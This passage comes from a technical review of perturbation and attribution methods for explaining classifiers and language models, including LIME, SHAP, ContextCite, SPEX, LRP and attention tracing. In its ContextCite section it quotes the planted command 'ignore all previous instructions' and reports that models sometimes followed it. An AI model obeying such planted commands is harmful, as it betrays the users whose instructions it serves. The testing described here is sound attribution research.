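where α and λ set the strength of the last two terms. The separation loss is low when the first module gives the correct class much more support than the second, relative to the other classes. The distance term keeps the scores of the two modules close, so the second module has to weaken the prediction with small changes to the attention. After training, the first set of weights marks supporting items and the second marks refuting ones.

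Chraki and colleagues show which changes are most effective when the classification step is linear. Slightly raising item j's score changes the output at a rate of aⱼ × (hⱼ − z), where hⱼ now stands for the output that the item would give alone. This is the weight path from the first section, and in the three-item bag it equals −0.12 for A, +0.54 for B and −0.42 for C. To weaken the positive verdict with the smallest change in scores, the second module would first lower B's score and then raise C's. This would move attention from the item that supports the verdict to the one that opposes it. A would hardly be involved, even though it has 60% of the original weight.

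The results in the table don't make perturbation unnecessary, because Single explains the standard network as it stands, while CAR-MIL replaces it. On the digit bags, their scores for both kinds of item are also close, at 87.7 and 89.7 respectively, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 0.9. CAR-MIL's lead on adjacent pairs is larger, but its results there vary more between runs. Overall, CAR-MIL was about as accurate as the standard network, or more accurate, on five pathology datasets.

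### Whole tissue slides

Most slides have no reliable patch labels, so the evidence from pathology comes mainly from removal tests. Hense and colleagues scored their tests by the area under the prediction curve, where lower is better. They used correctly classified slides from four tasks: finding tumour in lymph nodes, telling two types of lung cancer apart, predicting infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), and predicting a mutation in the gene TP53. The table includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score backwards through the network to the patches.

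| Network and task | Random | Attention | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling, tumour | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Attention pooling, lung cancer type | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Attention pooling, HPV | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Attention pooling, TP53 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Transformer, tumour | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Transformer, lung cancer type | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
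| Transformer, HPV | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Transformer, TP53 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Single beats attention in seven of the eight rows. The exception is the transformer that predicts TP53, in which the patches exchange information before the classification step. With attention pooling, Single's lead is smallest for tumour detection, where one visible kind of tissue determines the label, and largest for TP53.

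Some of the same researchers later ran a much larger benchmark in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026). It covered four classification tasks, four that predict survival, and two that predict a number, such as the activity of a gene. They trained three kinds of network: attention pooling, a transformer, and a Mamba network, which processes the patches as a sequence before attention pooling. They paired each network with two encoders, which turn patches into representations, for a total of 60 settings.

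They compared attention, Single, LRP and three gradient methods. One of these, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients as the input grows from zero to its actual value. They removed the patches of each slide in steps of 1%, once with the most relevant first and once with the least relevant first, and computed

score = area with the least relevant removed first − area with the most relevant removed first

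A good ranking keeps the output high for as long as possible in the first case and lowers it quickly in the second. They then ranked the six methods and a random order on every slide, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Across all settings, Single had an average rank of 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention and the two simpler gradient methods had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9.

Which method came first depended most on the kind of network. Single was best for attention pooling and Mamba, and LRP was best for transformers. For example, when an attention-pooling network predicted a measure of faulty DNA repair in breast cancer, Single had an average rank of 1.5 and LRP 2.1. When a transformer predicted kidney cancer survival, LRP had an average rank of 1.4 and Single 2.3.

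Attention did comparatively well on classification. It did not differ significantly from integrated gradients in one tumour-detection setting with attention pooling and one with Mamba. Chraki and colleagues, who had patch labels for the same tumour dataset, also found that ordinary attention pooling located tumour patches well, scoring 93.2 out of 100. A transformer's combined attention weights scored only 28.2, although the transformer classified the slides almost perfectly.

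One test in the benchmark doesn't depend on removing patches. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained transformers to predict a gene's total activity in a region of breast tissue, then compared the heatmaps with measurements of that gene at each patch, which the networks were never given. For the gene FASN, the maps from Single, LRP and integrated gradients mostly correlated with the measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides, and attention's correlations were consistently lower. Four slides is a small sample, and a network could predict the total from something other than the places where the gene is active. Still, a resemblance between the perturbation method and the test can't explain this result.

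### Where single-patch tests go wrong

The success of Single in attention-pooling networks seems odd at first, because Single ignores the attention weights. When a bag holds only one item, the softmax gives that item a weight of 1 whatever its score, so Single ranks the items by content alone. A heatmap of the weights, by contrast, ignores the content. In the three-item bag, the Single scores are the items' values: 0 for A, +2 for B and −4 for C.

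Single can give a high score to an item that the network almost ignored. If we add a fourth item with a value of +10 and an unnormalised attention of 0.01, Single ranks it first, with a score of 10, but removing it from the bag lowers the output by only about 0.01. The benchmark suggests that such cases don't dominate on real slides, or Single would have ranked lower, but they could still occur on a particular slide.

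A bag of one patch may also be unlike anything the network was trained on, and a network can accept such a bag without having learned to judge it. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removing patches causes no such problem in multiple instance learning, because the networks accept bags of different sizes, but they trained theirs on samples of 2,048 patches per slide. On one slide that Hense and colleagues examined, a transformer put the probability of HPV close to 0, yet it scored every patch by itself between 0.95 and 0.97. They found the same pattern on various other slides. A pathologist looking at those scores would have concluded that the whole slide showed signs of an infection that the network had ruled out.

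The removal test may also favour Single. When the least relevant patches are removed first, only the top few per cent remain near the end, and a ranking does well if those patches alone give a high output. Single measures something very similar. But LRP came close to Single without running the network on any small bags, so this can't explain the whole gap between Single and attention.

Removing patches one at a time has the opposite weakness when several groups of patches can each support the diagnosis. In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) looked for small sets of patches that preserved an attention-pooling network's predicted class and lowered its probability by at most 0.05. In the setting with the smallest sets, 73% of breast tissue slides had at least two such sets with no patch in common. If either set is enough, deleting one patch, or even one whole set, may change almost nothing. Single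 is less affected because it tests each patch without the others in the bag.

The same redundancy weakens a common argument against attention. Across nine datasets and nine network designs, Li and Su found that removing the patches with the most attention changed the F1 score by only 0.033. The networks may still have used those patches, since others could have replaced them. Keeping only those patches is a more informative test, and it lowered the F1 score by 0.078, so they were not quite enough. On the breast slides, though, attention yielded at least two separate sufficient sets in 71% of slides, nearly as often as the dedicated search, while random choices of the same size did so in fewer than 1%.

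### The cost on thousands of patches

The slides in Hense and colleagues' experiments had an average of 10,454 patches, and some had up to 24,000. In attention pooling, the expensive step of turning patches into representations happens only once, because a patch's representation doesn't depend on the rest of the bag. The costs of the explanation methods differ in what comes afterwards:

| Method | Runs for 10,454 patches | Patches per run | Patch representations processed |
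|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 10,454 | About 10,000 |
| Single | 10,454 | 1 | About 10,000 |
| One Removed | 10,454 | 10,453 | About 109 million |
| LIME, keeping half the patches | About 40,000 | About 5,200 | About 200 million |

The figure of 40,000 runs is based on the same number of samples per patch as Early and colleagues used on colon tissue, 1,000 subsets for an average of 264 patches. The 1,000 samples that the official LIME package draws for an image would be too few to determine 10,454 separate coefficients. MILLI's small subsets would reduce the computation per run, but according to Early and colleagues, its total computation still grows with the square of the number of patches. Hense and colleagues considered this infeasible for slides and used Single as their only perturbation method. The 2026 benchmark also left out LIME and MILLI, so its results are good evidence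 for perturbing single patches but provide little evidence about LIME.

A user can make LIME practical by merging patches into a few hundred regions, but this can hide opposite effects within one region, as happened when B and C became a single item. One Removed is a better option for someone with access to the inside of an attention-pooling network. The formula from the first section gives the change in the weighted sum when a patch is removed, so One Removed needs only this small correction and one run of the classification step per patch. It gives the exact removal effect of every patch, including the change in the other patches' weights, without passing 109 million representations through the network. In a transformer, each patch changes the representations of the others, so this shortcut doesn't work and every removal needs a full run of the network.

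## Do other perturbation methods do better, and do they work on large language models?

No other perturbation method beats LIME for every purpose, because the methods measure different things. Some of them work on large language models. Finding which sentences of a supplied text led a model to make a statement can take as few as 32 runs, but finding combinations of words that matter together takes thousands.

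### What each method removes, weights and reports

LIME removes random sets of items from the input, gives more weight to altered copies that resemble the original, and reports the coefficients of a linear surrogate. Four other well-known methods differ in at least one of these choices.

Occlusion removes one item at a time and reports how much the output changes. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced for images in 2018, removes random sets of regions and scores each region by the average output over the copies that keep it. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but it uses a different kernel and requires the scores to add up to the output. Anchors, which the creators of LIME introduced in 2018, reports a rule instead of scores. It looks for a small set of items that, when left in place, almost always keeps the predicted class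 (for example, in 95% of altered copies), whatever happens to the other items.

| Method | Removes | Weights the copies | Reports | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One item at a time | One copy per item | Removal effect | −0.30, +0.77, −0.47 |
| LIME, default for images | Random sets | By closeness to the original | Coefficients | +0.32, +1.61, −0.76 |
| RISE | Random sets | Equally | Average output when the item stays | +0.07, +0.84, −0.97 |
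| KernelSHAP | Random sets | Most weight to nearly full and nearly empty copies | Coefficients that add up to the output | +0.25, +1.78, −1.83 |
| Anchors | Random sets of items outside the rule | Equally | A rule | "If B is present, the bag is positive" |

RISE and LIME rank items identically if each item stays with probability one half, independently of the others, and LIME uses a very wide kernel. An item's RISE score is then the average output over all copies plus half its LIME coefficient. But when the output is a probability, RISE scores can't be negative, so a positive score doesn't mean that an item supports the class.

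The rule from Anchors is correct for every bag made from these three items. All four bags containing B are positive, compared with two of the four containing A and two of the four containing C. The rule is easy to read, and a user can see from it that B is enough for a positive verdict. It doesn't show that C pushes towards a negative one, and it may fail for a bag with a fourth item.

### The Shapley value

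The averages that SHAP reports are *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. For the three-item bag, the table gives the change in the output as each item arrives, in every possible order:

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | +0.67 | −0.47 |
| A, C, B | 0 | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| B, A, C | −1.33 | +2.00 | −0.47 |
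| B, C, A | −0.30 | +2.00 | −1.50 |
| C, A, B | +3.43 | +0.77 | −4.00 |
| C, B, A | −0.30 | +4.50 | −4.00 |
| **Average** | **+0.25** | **+1.78** | **−1.83** |

Each row adds up to 0.2, the output for the full bag, so the averages do too. For n items the formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain item i, |S| is the number of items in S, and v(S) is the output when only the items in S are present.

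With 20 items there are over a million sets, so KernelSHAP samples them and fits a weighted regression. As Sarpong and Commey note, a regression with the right weights gives exactly the Shapley values. A copy with k of the n items left gets the weight

(n − 1) / ( C(n, k) × k × (n − k) )

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items. The formula gives the full and the empty copy infinite weight, which means that the surrogate has to match both exactly. With ten items, a copy missing one item counts 70 times as much as a copy missing five, and so does a copy with only one item left. LIME gives such a nearly empty copy very little weight.

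With three items, KernelSHAP gives the six partial bags the same weight, so it differs from LIME with equal sample weights only in having to match the full and empty bags. With equal weights, LIME's coefficients were +0.45, +1.98 and −1.63, which add up to 0.80. KernelSHAP subtracts 0.20 from each so that they add up to 0.2.

A's removal effect, Shapley value and default LIME coefficient are all correct, but they answer different questions:

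- **How would the output change if A were missing from this bag?** It would rise by 0.30.
- **How much of the output of 0.2 should we credit to A, if every order of arrival counts equally?** 0.25.
- **What does A add in the linear formula that best predicts the output for bags similar to this one?** 0.32.

A pathologist who wants to know whether the prediction would stay the same without patch A needs the removal effect. Patch A's Shapley value has the opposite sign, so it would be misleading here.

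### A proof that some explanations can be uninformative

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this mismatch can be as bad as possible for explanation methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. In a complete method, the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a baseline, a set of reference inputs. In a linear method, if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

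Consider a model with one feature, an input at 0 and a baseline of two inputs at −1 and +1. Completeness leaves only one possible score:

f(0) − ( f(−1) + f(+1) ) / 2

Three models can all have a slope of 1 near the input, with f(0) = 0 and f(−1) = −1, and still get different scores. If f(+1) is 1, the score is 0. If the model bends upwards further out and f(+1) is 5, the score is −2, and if it bends downwards and f(+1) is −3, the score is +2. The proof generalises this by constructing, for any local behaviour and any score, a model that has both.

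Suppose that a user wants to know from the score whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Call the worst-case probability of a correct answer *sensitivity* for models in which it rises and *specificity* for models in which it falls. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 without any explanation.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The feature has to vary continuously around its current value, with some baseline values outside the neighbourhood of interest. The class of possible models also has to be flexible enough to bend outside that neighbourhood, as neural networks of reasonable size are. A word that is either present or absent doesn't vary continuously, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to SHAP scores for deleted words, but A's positive Shapley value is a similar problem.

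The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which says that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't cover LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to any particular value. LIME may still fail, but its failures have to be established by experiment.

A worst-case result also leaves open how trained networks behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the explanations to predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks but were also close to guessing on images. The image result is weak evidence against LIME, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated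 every pixel as a feature and drew only 100 samples, far fewer than the coefficients to be estimated.

Stating a precise question and testing it directly avoids the theorem's limits. For example, one can test whether a model reacts to a watermark by changing the watermark many times and recording the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten pixels, a change of up to 5% in their values and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs detect a reaction of more than 1% at least 90% of the time, without false alarms. By their formula, a single pixel would need only five runs, so the number of runs grows very quickly with the number of features. Questions about removal take fewer runs, and one is enough to check whether the verdict stays the same without B.

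Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) reached a similar result in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They applied SHAP and three other methods to features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, during sentiment classification. The methods agreed with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but agreed poorly with the measured effects of switching features off or turning them up. Part of this gap may arise because the methods explained small classifiers trained on the features, while the effects were measured on the language model's own output.

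### Which sentences led to a statement?

Applying LIME to a large language model raises two problems. The model writes text instead of choosing from a list of classes, so there is no single class probability to explain. Each run also takes a lot of computation, and the input may be a long article or several documents, so running the model on LIME's default of 5,000 altered copies is rarely feasible.

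Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, dealt with both. Their method explains a statement that the model has already written, using a text that the user supplied:

1. It splits the supplied text into *sources*, usually sentences.
2. It makes between 32 and 256 copies of the text, deleting each source with probability one half.
3. For each copy, it computes the probability p that the model would write the same statement again, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but this quantity has no limits, so it suits a linear surrogate better.
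4. It fits a linear surrogate with Lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the scores.

This is essentially LIME without a kernel. It needs few copies because a statement usually depends on a handful of sources. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences, although an ordinary regression would need at least 99 to determine 98 coefficients and a constant.

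A high score means that the sentence led the model to make the statement, whether or not it supports the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, ContextCite should point to the misread sentence. No source should get a high score if the model answers from what it learned in training. However, ContextCite leaves the earlier part of the response in place when it explains a later sentence, so deleting the original source of a fact may make little difference if the model has already repeated the fact there.

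The evaluation used two 2024 models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. One measure was how far the log-probability of the statement fell when the one, three or five highest-scoring sources were deleted. The other was the rank correlation between the actual effects of random deletions and the effects predicted from the scores. With 32 copies, ContextCite consistently matched or beat gradients, average attention, similarity of meaning, and deleting each sentence separately. Average attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi, so a user would have had to check it on each model before relying on it.

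Like other removal tests, both measures favour methods that work by removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a more independent test by hiding commands such as "ignore all previous instructions" in the supplied text. When the model followed the planted command, ContextCite ranked that command first more than 95% of the time. Like single planted words, though, planted commands are an easy case for a linear surrogate.

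Deleting sentences probably also produces more natural inputs than masking words, because an article with some sentences missing is still ordinary text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated kind of change and the model's training included inputs changed in that way. By this standard, masking is a valid test only for a model whose training included masked text.

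Another approach, ReAgent, replaces each word with plausible alternatives. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with occlusion and LIME on six models, but uses only seven prompts, too few to establish a ranking. Removal tests may also need adjusting for large language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that these tests can be unfair when one method's scores cause more information loss than another's, and proposes correcting for the expected loss.

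### Combinations of words

One score per item can't describe how items work together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that such scores can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. In the three-item bag, the linear surrogate with equal sample weights has an R² of 0.65. Adding a term for each pair of items raises it to 0.97, but the surrogate then uses seven numbers to describe eight outputs.

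The number of possible word combinations grows rapidly with the length of the input. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and over 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) is a method for finding the important combinations without trying them all. It assumes that only a few combinations matter and that most of these are small. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Each important combination then leaves a distinctive pattern in the outputs. SPEX decodes the pattern to identify the words, subtracts their joint effect and looks for the next combination.

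In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word one score will score "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX identifies them as a pair. SPEX also works on inputs too long for earlier methods that handle combinations. On these inputs, it predicted the model's outputs for randomly masked text up to 20% better than methods that give each item one score.

SPEX can also help diagnose errors. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the people on the track. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction between these and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model answered as if this were the familiar puzzle,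 without accounting for the change.

The main drawback of SPEX is that it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 items. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this roughly tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations within it usually matter too. In two tasks, when a combination was among the strongest, more than 80% of the combinations formed by removing one item were as well. Decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX fits a series of small trees to the outputs on masked inputs and extracts the important combinations from them. It predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a Lasso surrogate with one coefficient per item.

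Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of this comparison because it had an R² below zero in earlier tests, which is worse than always predicting the average output. This doesn't mean that the Shapley values were wrong, because the test required predicting many outputs with about half the items masked at random, and Shapley values are meant to divide up a single output.

ProxySPEX can also switch off parts of the model instead of words. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found that interactions between attention heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Removing heads one at a time would therefore give an incomplete account of what they do.

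The evidence for these methods is still narrow. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose five levels of evidence for explanation methods, one of which requires tests on dozens of varied tasks. They count SPEX, which Yu helped develop, among the methods that struggle to meet some of the levels. The main SPEX experiments used three datasets and models that are small by 2026 standards, with at most 3 billion parameters.

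### Learning which attention weights to use

All these methods start again with every new text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead used deletions to learn which of a model's attention weights predict removal effects. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head one coefficient θ and scores a source by

score = Σ θₕ × (attention that head h pays to the source)

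where the sum covers all heads in all layers. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 training examples, hid random sets of words from the attention step in 32 copies of each, and chose the values of θ that best predicted the change in the probability of the response. This took about 64,000 runs. For a new text, AT2 needs only the attention weights, and even recomputing those takes less than half the time of one run.

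| Method | Runs for a text of 100 sentences | Scores combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100 | No |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | No |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 | Yes |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | Yes |
| AT2 | Less than one, after 64,000 for training | No |

After about 2,000 texts, AT2 has used less computation, including its training, than a method that runs the model 32 times per text. It predicted the effects of deletions about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each text using many deletions, and clearly better than gradients or average attention. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well on question answering and summaries as coefficients learned from those tasks. AT2 also worked when the sources were the reasoning steps a model wrote before its final answer.

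These results help explain why the debate about attention has been hard to settle. Averaging over heads mixes useful weights with irrelevant ones, and only deletions showed which were which. But AT2 requires access to the attention weights, which rules out most commercial models. It also gives each head the same coefficient for every text, so it can't account for a head that passes on different information from one word to the next.

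The training signal matters too. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) presents ExpNet, which also learns word scores from attention, here in BERT's last layer, but trains on words that people or another language model marked as important. ExpNet matched human choices better than 13 other methods, including LIME, on all three tasks. This makes its explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

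AT2's approach doesn't carry over to a classifier with a single attention-pooling step, because such a classifier has one set of weights and therefore only one coefficient to learn. If A, B and C have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, multiplying them all by that coefficient can keep or reverse their order, but it can't put B first.

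## What are the alternatives to perturbation?

An analyst with access to a trained network's internals can explain a prediction from the network's own computation instead of from altered inputs. If the classifier has not been trained yet, it can be designed so that its output is a sum with one interpretable term per item. Both approaches avoid LIME's random sampling, but in both the aggregation weights still come from a network that nobody can interpret directly.

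### Gradients and relevance propagation

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a classifier's output rises with the amount of tumour tissue x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. For a slide with x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without any tumour tissue. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input:

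IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path)

On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The result depends on the baseline. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applied integrated gradients inside single layers of BERT and checked whether contributions measured separately for the attention step and the rest of the layer agreed with those measured for the whole layer. The baseline for the attention step affected the agreement more than any other factor tested.

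Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the last layer, then among the units that feed those, and so on back to the input. In a linear step, each unit receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

relevance passed from j to i = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σ xₖwₖⱼ) × relevance of j

The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. In a linear network, each feature receives its coefficient times its value, which is its removal effect. The procedure takes one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it by multiplying the input by a gradient computed with modified rules at the nonlinear steps.

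LRP needs extra rules for transformers, and results labelled "LRP" may come from different sets of rules. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks between them.

### Should propagation explain the weights too?

An attention step multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that conservation can fail badly in transformers. It proposed "detaching" part of the computation, or treating it as constant while computing the explanation. In the attention step, the weights are held constant, so all the relevance goes to the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared this version, CP-LRP, with AttnLRP (2024), which passes relevance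 through the weights as well.

In the three-item bag, CP-LRP gives each item its weight times its value: 0 for A, +0.60 for B and −0.40 for C. AttnLRP first splits each of these products equally between the value and the weight. It then converts the relevance R of the weights into relevance for the scores:

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ × ( R(aᵢ) − aᵢ × ΣR(a) )

The scores are the natural logarithms of 6, 3 and 1, which are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. For A, the rule gives 1.79 × (0 − 0.6 × 0.1) = −0.11. Each score in attention pooling depends only on its own item, so we can add the −0.11 to the half that went to A's value, which is zero.

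| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | −0.30 | +0.77 | −0.47 |
| CP-LRP (weights constant) | 0 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| AttnLRP (weights explained too) | −0.11 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| AttnLRP, exponentiated scores doubled | −0.15 | +0.78 | −0.35 |

CP-LRP can't reflect that A dilutes the other items, while AttnLRP gives A the correct negative sign. But doubling all the exponentiated scores, to 12, 6 and 2, changes AttnLRP's results, even though it leaves the weights and the output unchanged for every possible bag. The results also add up to 0.29 instead of 0.2, so the softmax rule doesn't preserve the total here.

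You et al. prove that AttnLRP's rule for products has a similar flaw. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the rule's equal splits give the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

They then tested the methods on BERT with short film-review sentences (SST) and longer film reviews (IMDB). They measured how well each method's scores correlated with the effects of masking single words. They also ran removal tests, scored by the gap between the results of removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant words first. The table includes attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the value vectors.

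| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word removal effects | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

Explanations that held the weights constant matched the effects of removing words much better on SST, even though removing a word changes the weights. You et al. suggest that AttnLRP's account of the weights is often wrong. AttnLRP approximates the softmax with a straight line around the current scores, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as masking a word. It can also credit items for uniform attention, which is just the softmax's default. Most of the gain from holding the weights constant came in the middle and later layers.

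A low correlation in this table doesn't prove that LRP is unfaithful. On IMDB, ranking words by their single-word removal effects worked much worse than ranking them by either version of LRP when many words were removed, probably because long reviews contain redundant words. LRP was also among the best methods in removal tests on tissue slides.

### Tracing an attention score

LRP can assign relevance to a score, but it doesn't identify the property of a word that attracted the attention. The Anthropic research on "Aunt Sally" addresses this. Kamath and colleagues first used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few active features out of a very large number. A score before the softmax then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

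score = Σ xᵢ yⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for constants and for what the features miss

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i at the word that attends, yⱼ is the strength of feature j at the word it attends to, u and v are the features' directions, and W combines the query and key matrices. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the score.

In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. With the attention weights held constant, the trace showed only that the answer came from the "B" in the list of options. The pairs showed that the responsible heads attend to words carrying a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing this feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer.

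Kamath and colleagues also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and another when they didn't, whereas the researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". LIME couldn't reveal this mechanism, though it might give "banana" and "yellow" large coefficients.

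The trace is still incomplete. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully determine how the "correct answer" feature arose, because their features missed part of the computation, which obscured the inputs from other words. They also left out the effect of word position. In the Aunt Sally example, they had to alter 3% to 10% of all heads to change the answer, and they suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many alterations.

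*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) found that explanations of single examples don't always generalize. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. The feature pairs suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers substituted different years into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

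Another head directed 0.87 of its attention from the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia features into the position of the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The head seems to respond to a country that doesn't fit the context, which a heatmap highlighting the "a" would not have shown. In both cases, tracing helped the researchers decide what to change in the input, but they still tested their account by perturbation.

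### Networks that explain themselves

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed building the explanation into the classifier:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Each hᵢ(x) is a single number that measures how strongly an understandable concept is present, and θᵢ(x) is that concept's coefficient for this input. The number of concepts k should be small. The concepts may be the input features themselves, or the network may learn them. Each learned concept can be illustrated with the training examples that activate it most.

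The form alone guarantees very little. The function f(x) = x² fits it if h(x) = x and θ(x) = x. At x = 3 the coefficient is 3, and 3 × 3 = 9 is exactly right. But a small increase in x raises the output by 6 per unit, because the coefficient grows too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore add a penalty during training:

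‖ ∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x) ‖

where J contains the derivatives of the concepts. The second term is the change in output if the coefficients stayed fixed, so the penalty measures the part that comes from changes in the coefficients. In attention pooling, this corresponds to the weight path. In the example it is 6 − 3 = 3. A strong penalty makes the coefficients behave like those of a linear model near the input.

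On handwritten digits, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting. On the COMPAS data, which contain risk scores for reoffending, the network reached 82.02% accuracy, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. The network's explanations changed far less between similar inputs than those of LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. But LIME and SHAP were run with only 100 samples per explanation, so part of their instability was probably sampling noise.

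**Additive multiple instance learning.** Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, changed one step of attention pooling. The standard network adds up the weighted representations and classifies the sum. Theirs classifies each weighted representation separately and adds up the results:

f(x) = c(a₁h₁) + c(a₂h₂) + … + c(aₙhₙ)

Every patch of a tissue slide then has an exact contribution to each class, positive or negative. In the three-item bag, c passes its input through unchanged, so the two designs are identical and the contributions are 0, +0.60 and −0.40. These add up to 0.2, but they don't measure the effect of removing an item. Item A contributes 0, yet removing it raises the output because the softmax redistributes its weight.

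A designer could prevent this by computing each item's weight from that item alone, without a softmax. Contributions would then equal removal effects, even when several items are removed together. But the network could no longer represent combinations. For example, no fixed contributions for an 8 and a 9 can produce an output of 1 when both are present and 0 when either is alone. *Sum-of-Parts* shows that the minimum error of models with one term per feature grows rapidly with the number of interacting features.

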